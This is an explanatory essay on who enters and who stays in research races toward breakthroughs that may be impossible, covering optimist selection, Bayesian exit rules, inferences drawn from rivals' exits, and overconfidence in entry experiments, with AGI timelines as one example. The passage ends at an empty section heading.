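# Who enters and who stays in races for breakthroughs that may not be possible

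## What is a race of disputed feasibility, and how does it sort people by belief?

A race of disputed feasibility is a contest to be first to a breakthrough when informed people disagree about whether, or how soon, anyone can achieve it. Most economic models of research races leave out this disagreement by assuming that the invention is possible and treating only its date as uncertain. That assumption suits some real contests well. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives the example of a race that the drug company Eli Lilly organised in the 1970s to make synthetic human insulin. The work had four stages, and people at the time thought each was technically feasible.

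In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced that they had achieved cold fusion, producing energy from fusion at room temperature. They announced it early because they feared a rival team. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, but most failed, and research dwindled. A few scientists, among them Peter Hagelstein at MIT, still believed there was something real in the original result and carried on.

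People who think a goal is impossible have little reason to join a race for it and good reason to leave if they have already joined. The participants therefore tend to be more confident that the goal is achievable than informed people in general are. This tendency is known as the selection of optimists. It can occur without anyone being foolish, and it does not show whether the optimists are right.

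The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may be sorting people in the same way, since informed people disagree about how fast AI will advance. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 among the public.

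### What keeps someone in

A person can stay in a race because they believe that the goal is possible, that it is near, that they are better placed than their rivals, or that the prize is large. These beliefs can move in opposite directions. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) illustrates this with the search for planets around other stars. A doctoral student who considered joining the astronomer Michel Mayor's search in the early 1980s faced two risks: such planets might not exist, and another team might find one first. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate with Mayor, a decade of empty results had lowered hopes of finding anything, but it had also discouraged many competitors. Queloz could be less hopeful about the planets than the earlier student and still have as good a reason to join. He and Mayor found one in 1995 and won a Nobel Prize for it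 in 2019.

A feasibility belief is the probability a person gives to the goal being achievable by a particular route within a particular period. Someone may be sure that a goal is possible but doubt that anyone will reach it in twenty years, or may abandon one method and pursue the same goal by another they trust more. In the standard economic model of a search with a single project, failures make the searcher steadily more pessimistic until the search ends. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) instead models a searcher with infinitely many different projects, where losing hope in one necessarily raises hope in those still unexplored, and the search never ends.

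### Priors, odds and a rule for staying

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a hypothesis before seeing a given piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that because priors account for a hypothesis's initial plausibility, an extraordinary claim needs exceptionally strong evidence to overcome its low prior.

Changes in belief are easiest to calculate using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 25%, for example, is odds of one third. Evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a racer pursuing a feasible goal has a chance h of succeeding each year, then a year without success has probability 1 − h if the goal is feasible and probability 1 if it is impossible.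 Each failed year therefore multiplies the odds that the goal is feasible by 1 − h.

People who make this calculation correctly from the same facts will still disagree if they started with different priors. If they share a prior, they disagree only because they have different information. Economists have mostly assumed common priors. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris asked why economists accept that tastes differ from person to person but have been so unwilling to accept that priors do too. The assumption matters because Robert Aumann's agreement theorem shows that rational people who share a prior, and who have common knowledge of one another's current probabilities, cannot disagree. *Common Priors*, by Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, points out that people can easily disagree when they don't share a prior.

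Now for the decision itself. Let p be a racer's feasibility belief, h the yearly chance of success if the goal is feasible, V the value of the prize and c the cost of racing for a year. The racer pays c whatever happens and collects V with probability p × h. For someone who cares only about the average return, a further year is worth its cost as long as

p × h × V ≥ c, or equivalently p ≥ c / (h × V).

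It is enough to look one year ahead, because failure can only lower p. If a year is not worth paying for now, no later year will be. Three of the four beliefs appear in the rule directly, as p, h and V. The fourth, that one is better placed than one's rivals, has to enter through h, read as one's own chance of succeeding first.

### Ten candidates

Take h = 0.3, V = 40 and c = 3. The cutoff is 3 / (0.3 × 40) = 3 / 12, or 25%. Ten candidates have the same facts, the same costs and the same view of the prize, and they differ only in their priors, which run from 5% and 10% up to 50% in steps of five points. Six of them reach the cutoff and enter. (The candidate at exactly 25% is indifferent, and the rule counts that as staying.)

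Each failed year then multiplies everyone's odds by 0.7. The candidate who starts at 40% has odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.667. After one failed year the odds are 0.467, a probability of 0.467 / 1.467, or 31.8%. After two they are 0.327, a probability of 24.6%, and this candidate quits. The table gives the same calculation for all six entrants. Its last row covers all ten candidates, assuming the four who stayed out follow the news and update the same way.

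| | At the start | After 1 failed year | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50% | 50% | 41.2% | 32.9% | 25.5% | 19.4%, quits |
| Starts at 45% | 45% | 36.4% | 28.6% | 21.9%, quits | |
| Starts at 40% | 40% | 31.8% | 24.6%, quits | | |
| Starts at 35% | 35% | 27.4% | 20.9%, quits | | |
| Starts at 30% | 30% | 23.1%, quits | | | |
| Starts at 25% | 25% | 18.9%, quits | | | |
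| Number still racing | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Racers' average starting belief | 37.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 50% | |
| Racers' average current belief | 37.5% | 34.2% | 30.8% | 25.5% | |
| Average current belief of all ten | 27.5% | 21.5% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 9.1% |

The racers' starting beliefs rise from column to column while their current beliefs fall. After three failed years, the last racer's confidence has roughly halved. Staying in the race is evidence that a racer started with a strong belief and still has one above the cutoff, but not that the racer has grown more confident. The racers' average belief is nonetheless 10 points above that of all ten candidates at the start and 13 points above it after three failed years, although all ten have drawn the same inference from every failure.

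A candidate who starts out confident enough that the breakthrough is possible can stay in the race through many years of failure. One who began 90% sure would quit only after the tenth failed year.

Slow updating also keeps people in the race. Suppose the candidate who starts at 35% multiplies the odds by 0.9 instead of 0.7 after each failure. After four failed years, that candidate is at 26.1% and still racing, while the one who started at 50% has left. The people who remain in a long race therefore tend to be those who respond weakly to evidence or who were hopeful to begin with.

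Slow updating need not be an error, however. Someone who thinks a feasible goal has only a 10% chance of yielding in a given year ought to multiply their odds that the goal is feasible by 0.9 after a failed year, because the failure is weak evidence. With a prize of 40, such a person would need a belief of 75% to enter, but with a prize of 120 the cutoff returns to 25%. An outside observer therefore can't distinguish a person who expects slow progress toward a very large prize from one who ignores bad news.

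### Optimism, error and taste for risk

The table doesn't show that the entrants are mistaken. If a careful reading of the evidence supported 27.5%, the average of all ten, the six entrants would be too hopeful by an average of ten points. If it supported 50%, five of the six would be too pessimistic, and the people who stayed out would be even further off.

Selection does affect the likely direction of errors. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considers rational agents with differing priors who each choose the action they think most likely to succeed. An agent is more likely to choose an action whose chances he has overestimated than one whose chances he has underestimated, because overestimated actions look better. People can therefore be over-optimistic about their own projects even if they form beliefs without bias. They also tend to expect to outperform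 others, and to credit success to their own choice while blaming failure on circumstances. So if a population's errors are as often high as low, its entrants will be too hopeful on average, but if the population as a whole is too pessimistic, its entrants may be the most accurate members.

Overconfidence is a narrower idea than optimism. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that the word covers. Overestimation is thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is wrongly rating oneself above others, as when the student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of one's estimates. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length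 of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. After a hard quiz, a student's guess about her own score stays too close to what she expected, and her guess about everyone else's stays closer still, so she overrates herself and overrates the others more. Because a breakthrough that may be impossible is an extremely hard task, inflated hopes of success would not be surprising in such a race, but on this account they need not come with an inflated sense of superiority over rivals.

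Overprecision differs from the other two errors because doubters can make it too. A sceptic who gives the goal a 1% chance when the evidence supports 15% is as overprecise as a believer who gives it 99% when the evidence supports 85%, but only the believer enters the race. The three errors may occur in the same people, since *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* found that they share a common core that is stable in a given person over time.

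Risk preference, how much a person likes or dislikes uncertain outcomes, is separate from belief. For the candidate at 50%, the first year of racing costs 3 and offers a 15% chance of 40 and an 85% chance of nothing. The average return is 6, yet a cautious person might refuse. Suppose a cautious candidate treats the prize as if it were worth 20, and one who likes risk treats it as if it were worth 80. Their cutoffs are then 50% and 12.5%. The cautious candidate would enter with a belief of 50% and the risk-seeking one with a belief of 15%, and an observer who sees only that both entered cannot tell them apart.

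*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game to show that people with different preferences and beliefs can make the same choice. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski described six types of proposer by combining two sets of preferences, selfish and fair-minded, with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish. He proposed asking people for their probabilities directly instead of inferring beliefs from choices. A claim that racers are optimists needs evidence of that kind, since a liking for risk would explain their entry equally well.

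### What the example leaves out

The ten candidates treat each year as a single trial and ignore their rivals' failures. Suppose instead that the six entrants make independent attempts on the same problem and all the results are public. Six failures in the first year multiply each entrant's odds that the breakthrough is possible by 0.7 six times, or by 0.118 in total. The most hopeful entrant's belief drops from 50% to 10.5%, and everyone quits at once. Only a candidate who had started at about 74% or more would go on. In Hussain's model, more rivals also make firms pessimistic faster, and with an unlimited number of them the race lasts only an instant. How much a rival's failure should count depends on how similar the attempts are, and a racer may also learn from a rival's exit, as in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007). Rivals can also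 provide good news. In a 1991 model by Choi, cited by Hussain, the race has stages, and the follower speeds up when a leader's advance shows that a doubtful step is possible.

Competition also lowers each racer's expected winnings, because a rival may succeed first. Suppose six people race, each with an independent 30% chance of success in the first year if the goal is feasible, and those who succeed in the same year share the prize. If the goal is feasible, the probability that at least one succeeds in the first year is 88%. Each racer can then expect a sixth of that, about 14.7% of the prize, instead of the 30% in the original example. The cutoff for the first year rises to 51%, so none of the six should have entered. Economists call this excess entry, meaning that more people enter than the prize can support and the average entrant loses. If the candidates foresee the competition, only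 the three who put feasibility at 40%, 45% and 50% enter. The cutoff is about 34% with three racers but more than 39% with four, so the candidate at 35% stays out. The three entrants' average belief is 45%, compared with 37.5% for the original six, so in this example foreseeing the competition strengthens the selection of optimists.

Candidates also differ in costs and wealth, which weakens the link between belief and staying in the race. A candidate who already has a laboratory and can race for 1 a year has a cutoff of 8.3%, and so will race with a belief of 10%. A candidate with savings of 6 and no backer must stop after two years at the original cost, even with a belief that would justify a third year. Where these differences are large, a race sorts people by their costs and wealth as much as by their beliefs.

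### When everyone shares one belief

The opposite case is a race with no disagreement. Klein and colleagues model a long succession of investors who start from a common prior and see every investment and every result, so they always share the same belief. When results arrive without delay, every investor invests everything available until the common belief falls to a threshold, and then investment stops for good. The threshold is the cost of investing divided by the rate of success if the technology works, which is the same as c / (h × V) because their model sets the prize to 1.

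In an illustration, Klein and colleagues use a cost of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.7, which gives a threshold of about 29%. By their formula, investors who begin at 40% continue for roughly 0.7 units of time before they all stop, and those who begin at 90% continue for about 4.4.

This pattern can fail when results take long enough to arrive. An investor may hold back for fear that an earlier one has already succeeded without yet knowing it. That fear fades as old results come in, and a later, less hopeful investor goes ahead. So the investors at work at a given moment are not always the most hopeful.

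If all ten candidates in the original example shared the same belief of 27.5%, their average, and the other numbers stayed the same, all ten would enter. After one failed year, their shared belief would fall to 21.0%, and all ten would leave. The racers would never believe more than the people around them, because everyone would hold the same belief. When the candidates disagree, fewer people start but the race lasts longer. Six enter, and four continue after the first failed year even though the average belief of all ten candidates has dropped below the cutoff. The number of racers later falls to two, then one.

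## Should the departure of pessimists change the minds of those who remain?

The ten candidates with different priors all had the same facts, so none learned anything when another quit. Real racers often know things their rivals do not. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing, which found that firms typically protect the profits from their inventions through secrecy and lead time. When firms hide their results, a rival's departure may be the only sign of what it has found.

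How much a rival's departure should change the minds of those who remain depends on why it left. If it left because of bad results that nobody else has seen, those who remain should become less hopeful, which corrects for the race having selected optimists. If it left because it had always thought the goal unlikely, they have learned nothing about the goal. The remaining group is then more optimistic on average, but only because a doubter has gone.

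### The survivor's curse

Moscarini and Squintani model two firms racing for a prize that only one can win. Both firms' chances depend on how promising the project is, which neither knows. Before the race, each firm receives a private signal that is informative but not conclusive. Each then pays a steady cost to stay in, and sees only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still in the race. A firm that leaves cannot return, because it has dismissed its research team and given up its facilities. The firms start from a common prior and know each other's costs, prizes and research efficiency.

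A firm quits when its expected rate of success falls to the cost of racing divided by the prize. This is the earlier rule for staying, with the expected rate written as the feasibility belief p times the yearly chance h.

The firm's estimate of that rate depends on what its rival does. Firms with better signals stay longer, so a rival that is still racing must have had a signal good enough to stay this long. Suppose signals run from 0 to 10, and any rival with a signal below 4 would have left by today. If the rival is still racing, the firm knows that the rival's signal is between 4 and 10, and might guess 7. If the rival then leaves, the firm learns that the signal was only 4 and immediately takes a worse view of the project, even though no experiment has failed that day.

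If a firm is already close to quitting when its rival leaves, it quits immediately and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. Each firm stays partly because the other does, since a rival that stays may have a signal well above the minimum for staying. Even with that possibility included, a firm's expected success rate only just covers its costs on the date when it plans to leave. If the rival leaves just before that date, the firm learns that the rival's signal was only at the minimum. Its expected success rate no longer covers its costs, so it leaves too.

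A firm may also regret leaving too early. If it quits long before its rival had planned to, it sees the rival carry on and learns that the rival's signal was better than it had assumed. Moscarini and Squintani call this the quitter's curse. It leads to too little research, while the curse of staying too long leads to too much.

A rival that never enters is worse news than one that enters and leaves almost at once. The early leaver's signal was just good enough for entry, while the signal of a firm that stayed out could have been anywhere below that level. Firms with middling signals therefore start the race and quit immediately if they find their rival has not started.

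Under the model, an outsider might also detect private information by seeing two firms with different costs leave together. If all signals were public, the less efficient firm would leave first, and the two would almost never leave together. With private signals, they can leave together because one firm's exit prompts the other's.

Moscarini and Squintani cite fifth-generation computing, an attempt in the 1980s to build massively parallel computers, as an example of research that several teams took up and then dropped. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, an American consortium, Britain's Alvey team and a European programme had all abandoned it by the early 1990s. But Moscarini and Squintani attribute this to the commercial failure of the few machines the teams produced. Everyone could see that failure, so the teams could have stopped at about the same time without learning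 anything from one another's exits.

A case from the display industry fits the model somewhat better. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) describes a new type of television screen that seemed very promising around 2006. The main competitors were Sony and a joint venture between Canon and Toshiba. Sony publicly abandoned the technology in 2009, and other firms soon followed. But they may have been reacting to the same market conditions as Sony.

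### One good signal and one bad

A small example shows how far one firm's exit can change another's belief. Two firms each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the goal is feasible. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether or not the goal is feasible. Each must then decide whether to begin an expensive next stage, which is worth its cost only if the firm puts the chance of feasibility at 60% or more.

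A good result multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, and a bad one multiplies them by 3/7.

| Results a firm knows about | Odds | Feasibility belief |
|---|---|---|
| Two good | 5.44 | 84% |
| One good | 2.33 | 70% |
| One good and one bad | 1 | 50% |
| One bad | 0.43 | 30% |
| Two bad | 0.18 | 16% |

A firm with a good result begins the next stage 70% confident that the breakthrough is possible. If its rival begins too, the rival must also have had a good result, and the firm's confidence rises to 84%. If the rival quits instead, its result must have been bad. The two results cancel out, so the firm's confidence falls back to 50% and it quits too. By then it has spent money on a stage it would not have begun if it had known both results.

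With a cutoff of 40%, the firm that quits is the one that regrets its decision. The firm with the bad result leaves because its belief is 30%. Its rival's belief then drops from 70% to 50%, which is still above the cutoff, so the rival carries on. The quitter can now infer that the rival's result was good, which raises its own belief to 50% too. It wishes it had stayed, but it cannot come back.

Suppose the cutoff is again 60% and five firms run independent tests. Two get good results and stay, and three get bad results and leave. The two that remain can work out all five results from who stayed and who left. Together these results give a belief of 30%, which is below the cutoff, so both should leave. In this case exits fully correct the selection of optimists, because the last two firms end up with the same belief as someone who had seen all the evidence.

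### The same exit from a gloomy rival

Suppose instead that the survivor knows its rival started with a feasibility belief of 20%, not 50%. A good test result would have raised the rival's belief to only 37%, below the 60% it needed to continue. The rival would have quit whatever its test showed, so the survivor learns nothing about the result from the exit. The survivor stays at 70% and continues.

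In both cases the rival runs a test and leaves, yet the survivor's belief should be 50% in one and 70% in the other. If the three firms that left the group of five were all pessimistic from the start, their exits give the remaining two no reason to lower their own beliefs.

Survivors should explain exits and stays in the same way. If some firms can leave because they began gloomy, others can stay because they began hopeful. A firm that began at 80% would still be at 63% after a bad result and would carry on, so its staying is as uninformative as a gloomy firm's leaving. A survivor might overlook this and attribute every departure to temperament, while treating the other remaining firm's persistence as evidence of a good result. It would then reach 84% in the five-firm example, compared with 30% under a common prior.

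Differing priors can also make an exit more informative. Suppose the survivor knows that its rival began at 80% and ran two tests. One bad result would not have made the rival leave, so both must have been bad. The survivor's belief then falls from 70% to 30%, a bigger drop than when the firms shared a prior. A known enthusiast's departure therefore deserves more attention than a known sceptic's. How much an exit reveals depends on whether the person who left would have stayed if their private evidence had been good.

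The survivor usually can't be sure why its rival left. Suppose it sees an even chance that the rival was a pessimist who would have left anyway, and an even chance that the rival shared its prior and would leave only after a bad result. The probability of an exit is then 65% if the goal is feasible and 85% if it is not. The exit lowers the survivor's estimate of the chance that the goal is feasible from 70% to 64%, and the survivor stays. It should quit only if it puts the chance that the rival was a pessimist below about 30%.

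*Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2009) models this problem with people who repeatedly and truthfully announce their beliefs. Each person's first announcement blends a prior with private evidence. Listeners who don't know the prior can't separate the two, so they learn only part of the evidence. If people's priors are unrelated, further rounds reveal nothing more. When a fixed amount of evidence is spread across a very large group, people end up disagreeing about as much as if no one had received any.

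By contrast, listeners who know one another's priors can recover all the evidence. They can also do so when priors are hidden but correlated, though this takes longer and requires much more statistical skill. A racer should therefore learn more when someone whose earlier views are on record leaves than when a stranger does. But an exit reveals much less than an announced probability, because it shows only that someone's belief fell below some cutoff.

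### Leaving for money or a better offer

The same calculation applies to exits that have nothing to do with feasibility. A firm that has run out of cash leaves whether its tests went well or badly. If the survivor thinks there is an even chance that its rival was out of cash, its belief falls to 64%, as it did when there was an even chance that the rival was gloomy. If it is certain that the rival was out of cash, its belief stays at 70%. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, an exit reveals the rival's signal exactly, but only because each firm knows the other's costs and prize. A survivor that doesn't know how much money its rival had, or what else the rival could have done with it, can't infer the signal exactly.

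Leaving for a better offer is slightly more informative, because it shows that the person valued staying less than the offer. Accepting a modest offer suggests that they did not think much of the project, but a very large one could tempt away a firm believer. A survivor also learns little from an exit when the reason for it is already public, such as a failed experiment reported in the newspapers, because they should already have taken that into account.

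### When is it reasonable to keep a different prior?

The survivor in these examples knew or guessed whether its rival shared its prior. Economists disagree about whether reasonable people can have different priors.

The case for a common prior draws on the agreement theorem, which Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The theorem requires common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's current probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced on Econlib, explain that people who share a prior cannot disagree under this condition because another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

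Racers with a common prior can still disagree while their beliefs are private, because Aumann's agreement theorem applies only once those beliefs are common knowledge. An exit reveals part of what the quitter believes. A survivor with the same prior can't dismiss the disagreement as a difference in outlook, because it must come from different evidence, and the quitter's evidence counts as much as equally good evidence of the survivor's own.

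On the other side, Morris compares priors to tastes on the basis of Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives both separately for each decision maker. The case for differing priors seems strongest for something nobody has ever built, because people have no record of similar attempts to start from. Two scientists could read every published result on a new kind of reactor and still begin with different views of how often such ideas work.

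One objection is that differing priors can explain too much. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) notes that they put almost no limits on how one person's beliefs relate to another's. A racer could dismiss any number of departures by saying that each person who left had been a pessimist all along. To guard against this, the racer could check whether the person had shown pessimism before leaving. If a colleague joined with high hopes, worked on the problem for three years and then left, a pessimistic prior is a poor explanation.

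Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, raises a different difficulty, about where priors come from. Suppose there were a gene for optimism, and you inherited it while your sister did not. You both had the same chance of inheriting it, and that chance was no higher in worlds where optimism was justified. Hanson argues that it would then be irrational for you to be more hopeful than she is just because of the gene. He imagines each person having beliefs about how priors are assigned before learning which prior they will get, and requires their actual prior to be consistent with those beliefs. Someone who keeps a differing prior must therefore believe that it tracks the truth better than other people's priors do.

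Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each has to think that the process that formed their own prior was more sensitive to the facts. Neither can accept that, whatever the true size of the universe, their priors were just as likely to have been swapped.

Hanson's argument matters even when an exit reveals no private information. A survivor may be right that its rival left because of a pessimistic prior, and that the exit therefore reveals nothing about the rival's test. But it still has to ask why its own prior deserves more trust. If the priors differ because one founder was raised to be more optimistic than the other, he would say that the survivor's extra confidence has no basis. The survivor could reject his consistency requirement because it relies on beliefs that nobody ever held, but it would still need some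 reason to think its prior is a good one, such as a better record on similar problems.

Those who remain are therefore wrong to ignore an exit when the quitter probably had evidence that they lack, and would probably have stayed if that evidence had been encouraging. Ignoring the exit is more reasonable when they had all seen the same evidence, or when the quitter had voiced the same doubts from the beginning.

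### How drug companies respond to rivals' failures

Firms seem to treat some exits as new information. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied clinical drug development from 1997 to 2014, concentrating on phase II trials, which are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a competitor drops a project, the remaining firms can hope for a larger share of the market, but they may also have learned that the approach is flawed. Krieger separated these effects by recording whether the failed project shared a market, a technology, or both with the firm's own project.

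Drug firms dropped their own projects at a 23% higher rate after another firm's drug based on the same technology failed. The increase was 18% when the failed drug was for a different market. When the failed drug shared both technology and market, the rate more than doubled, so bad news about the science outweighed the benefit of losing a competitor. Failures in the same market that involved a different technology had no effect on average, though they made firms less likely to quit where there were few competitors.

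Two similar projects might also fail around the same time for the same reason, without either firm reacting to the other. Krieger repeated the analysis on projects that were less likely to have ended because of their own results and still found the response. He also found that firms with projects in the final stage of trials reacted less to news of any kind, as they should if they already have a lot of their own evidence.

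The study is good evidence that firms learn from rivals' failures, but weaker evidence of how they interpret unexplained exits. Drug companies disclose failures promptly and publicly, so their competitors often know more than the fact that a rival left. The study also doesn't show whether firms reacted as strongly as they should have.

### Why a less informed firm can win more often

A firm that stays in the race can take full account of a rival's exit and still have good reason to continue. Awaya and Krishna model a race between an established firm and a startup that have the same costs, ability and prize. The only difference is that the established firm has better information about whether the innovation is feasible. They show that in one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone), the startup wins more often and earns more. When the gap in information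 is large, every equilibrium has this outcome.

To see how this works, suppose both firms start at 50% and need a belief of at least 25% to race. The established firm's test is right 80% of the time and the startup's is right 60% of the time. What happens depends on the two results:

- If both results are good, both firms race and eventually give up at the same time.
- If both are bad, the established firm stays out at 20%. The startup would have raced at 40% on its own evidence, but it sees that its rival is absent, falls to 14% and leaves at once.
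- If only the established firm's result is good, the startup sees its rival racing and infers the good result. It stays too, and again both eventually give up together.
- If only the startup's result is good, the established firm stays out at 20%. The startup drops from 60% to 27%, which is still above the cutoff, and races alone.

The firms are equally likely to win in every case except the last, where only the startup can win. The startup therefore wins more often overall.

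Waiting to find out what the startup knows isn't worth the cost to the established firm. Learning of a good result at the startup would raise the established firm's belief only from 20% to 27%, and the startup's behaviour would not reveal that result until late in the race. The startup, whose own information is poor, has much more to gain from watching its rival. When Awaya and Krishna change the model so that neither firm can see the other leave, the better informed firm earns more. In the original model, each firm still does better when its own test is more accurate, and the established firm would not gain by replacing its experienced researchers with people who know nothing about the problem.

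The startup's advantage can be small. In the numerical example, it races alone only while its belief falls from 27% to 25%, which gives it about a 3% chance of success. Other forces may matter more in practice. Awaya and Krishna cite a study of disk-drive makers by Mitsuru Igami, which attributes about 60% of the turnover among firms to the fact that established firms gain less from a new product, because the product replaces profits they already earn.

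A firm that stays in a race after a rival leaves has not necessarily ignored the departure. In the example, the startup continues even though it cut its belief by more than half when a better informed firm declined to race. An outsider who saw only that the startup continued might call it overconfident.

### Colleagues who disagree but stay

A pessimist's departure may also change how hard the remaining optimists work. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) models colleagues who openly hold different priors about how productive a technology is. They work together over two periods and all benefit from the team's output. A success in the first period reveals whether the technology's returns are high or low, and everyone who sees it adjusts their effort in the second.

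An optimist in such a team works harder at the start when her colleagues are more pessimistic. She expects an early success to prove her right and persuade them to work harder later, which benefits her. A pessimist has the opposite incentive, because he expects a success to disappoint his colleagues and make them work less. The optimist adds more effort than the pessimist withholds, because she expects more from future effort than he does. So if two teams have the same average optimism, the one with more disagreement produces more.

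Suppose a technology returns either 0.2 or 0.1 to each member of a two-person team, and both members value the two periods equally. By Bonomi's formula, an optimist who thinks the high return is 80% likely puts in effort of 0.193 in the first period if her colleague thinks it is 20% likely, and 0.182 if he agrees with her. The pessimist puts in 0.115 alongside her, compared with 0.122 alongside another pessimist. If he left and another optimist replaced him, she would reduce her effort by about 6%, but the team would still produce more because the new colleague would work much harder than the pessimist had. With a single technology, a team of complete optimists produces the most.

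Bonomi's model describes teams, and its central incentive does not apply to rivals in a race. A racer gains nothing by persuading a competitor to work harder for the same prize, and may prefer that the competitor stay pessimistic and leave. The model applies more naturally within a single firm, where an optimist who wants to convince a doubtful colleague has a reason to produce results early.

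## Are the people who enter overconfident, mistaken or fond of risk?

Entrepreneurs tend to think their own businesses have better prospects than other people's. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2012) reports that 81% of these entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. Only 39% gave a business like theirs a 70% chance or better.

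People in general may be overconfident and overrate their chances. Or people may misjudge their chances in both directions, and only those who overrate them enter. Or entrants may know the odds are poor and enter because they like long shots.

A liking for long shots can't fully explain why the founders surveyed by Cooper and colleagues thought success was likely, because someone who enters for that reason doesn't need to think so. But we can't tell from the survey whether people in general are biased this way or whether those who are biased are more likely to enter, because it covered only people who had started businesses.

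It is also unclear how wrong the answers were. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a 2003 study by Brian Headd, which found that about half of new firms close within four years and that the owners consider about two thirds of those closures unsuccessful. About a third of new firms therefore fail, so a founder who gave herself a 70% chance of lasting four years or leaving on good terms was roughly right. Over ten years, however, only 33.6% of new businesses survive, according to official American figures cited in *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022). The founders who felt certain were overconfident by either measure.

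### Betting on skill and betting on chance

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested in a laboratory whether overconfidence explains entry. Danková and Servátka (2019) later repeated the design and describe it in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*. In each round, every player has $10 and learns whether the market can support two, four, six or eight entrants. All the players then decide simultaneously whether to enter. Those who stay out keep their $10. Entrants who rank within the market's capacity share $50, with more for higher ranks, and the rest lose their $10. With a capacity of two, for example, the best entrant wins $33 and the second $17.

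The entrants' total profit is therefore $50 minus $10 for each entrant beyond capacity. The group breaks even with five entrants too many, and the average entrant loses money with six or more, which counts as excess entry.

Players' ranks depended on chance for twelve rounds and on their scores in a set of puzzles or a quiz on sport and current events for another twelve. Nobody learned their rank until the end. More people entered when skill decided the ranks, so profits were lower. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a general liking for gambles can't explain the difference. Most players forecast the number of entrants without bias, but they entered anyway because they believed other people would make the losses.

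For half of the sessions, the recruitment notice told volunteers that their pay would depend on their skill at trivia. Even more people entered the skill rounds in these sessions, and the online chapter *Overconfidence* reports that entrants lost money in most rounds. The volunteers came because they thought they were good at trivia, but they overlooked that everyone else had come for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake reference group neglect. If only the best 40% of a population volunteers, someone who beats 80% of the population will beat only half of her rivals.

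People drawn to a difficult research race could easily make the mistake of comparing themselves with scientists in general rather than with the other entrants. A scientist may be right that she is more capable than most scientists and still have no advantage over the ones who joined.

The experiment has not replicated well. Only two of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions included women, so Danková and Servátka repeated it with 59 men and 59 women. They found only very weak evidence that profits were lower when ranks depended on skill. Volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often than other players, the opposite of the original result. The women among them did worse than the men on the sports and current events quiz and sensibly stayed out more often. In a second experiment, they replaced the quiz with an addition task on which men and women did equally well. Neither skill-based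 ranking nor self-selection affected entry. Neglect of rivals' self-selection therefore seems to depend on the task and on who is playing. A study of trivia players is weak evidence that scientists or founders share it.

Hogarth and Karelaia also object to the inference. When few can win and people know nothing about their own ability, hardly anyone should enter. Once people have some idea of their ability, those who rate themselves highly have reason to enter. In one of Hogarth and Karelaia's simulated markets, where only the top 31% of candidates would succeed, 0.1% enter when their estimates of their own skill are uninformative, and 11.3% enter when those estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with actual skill. People with some information about their skill can therefore reasonably enter more often when success depends on skill than when it depends on chance.

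That objection applies to the comparison of entry rates but not to the losses. If people judge their chances correctly on average and care only about money, entrants as a group shouldn't lose money. The volunteers who lost in round after round must have misjudged their standing or gotten something besides money from playing.

People can neglect their rivals even when skill is not involved. *eBay's Crowded Evenings* finds that sellers set a disproportionate share of auctions to end in the hours when the most people are bidding, even though listings that end then are less likely to sell and fetch lower prices. This is more common among sellers who probably chose their time deliberately. They seem to have picked those hours for the number of buyers, without considering how many other sellers would do the same.

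### Easy contests and hard ones

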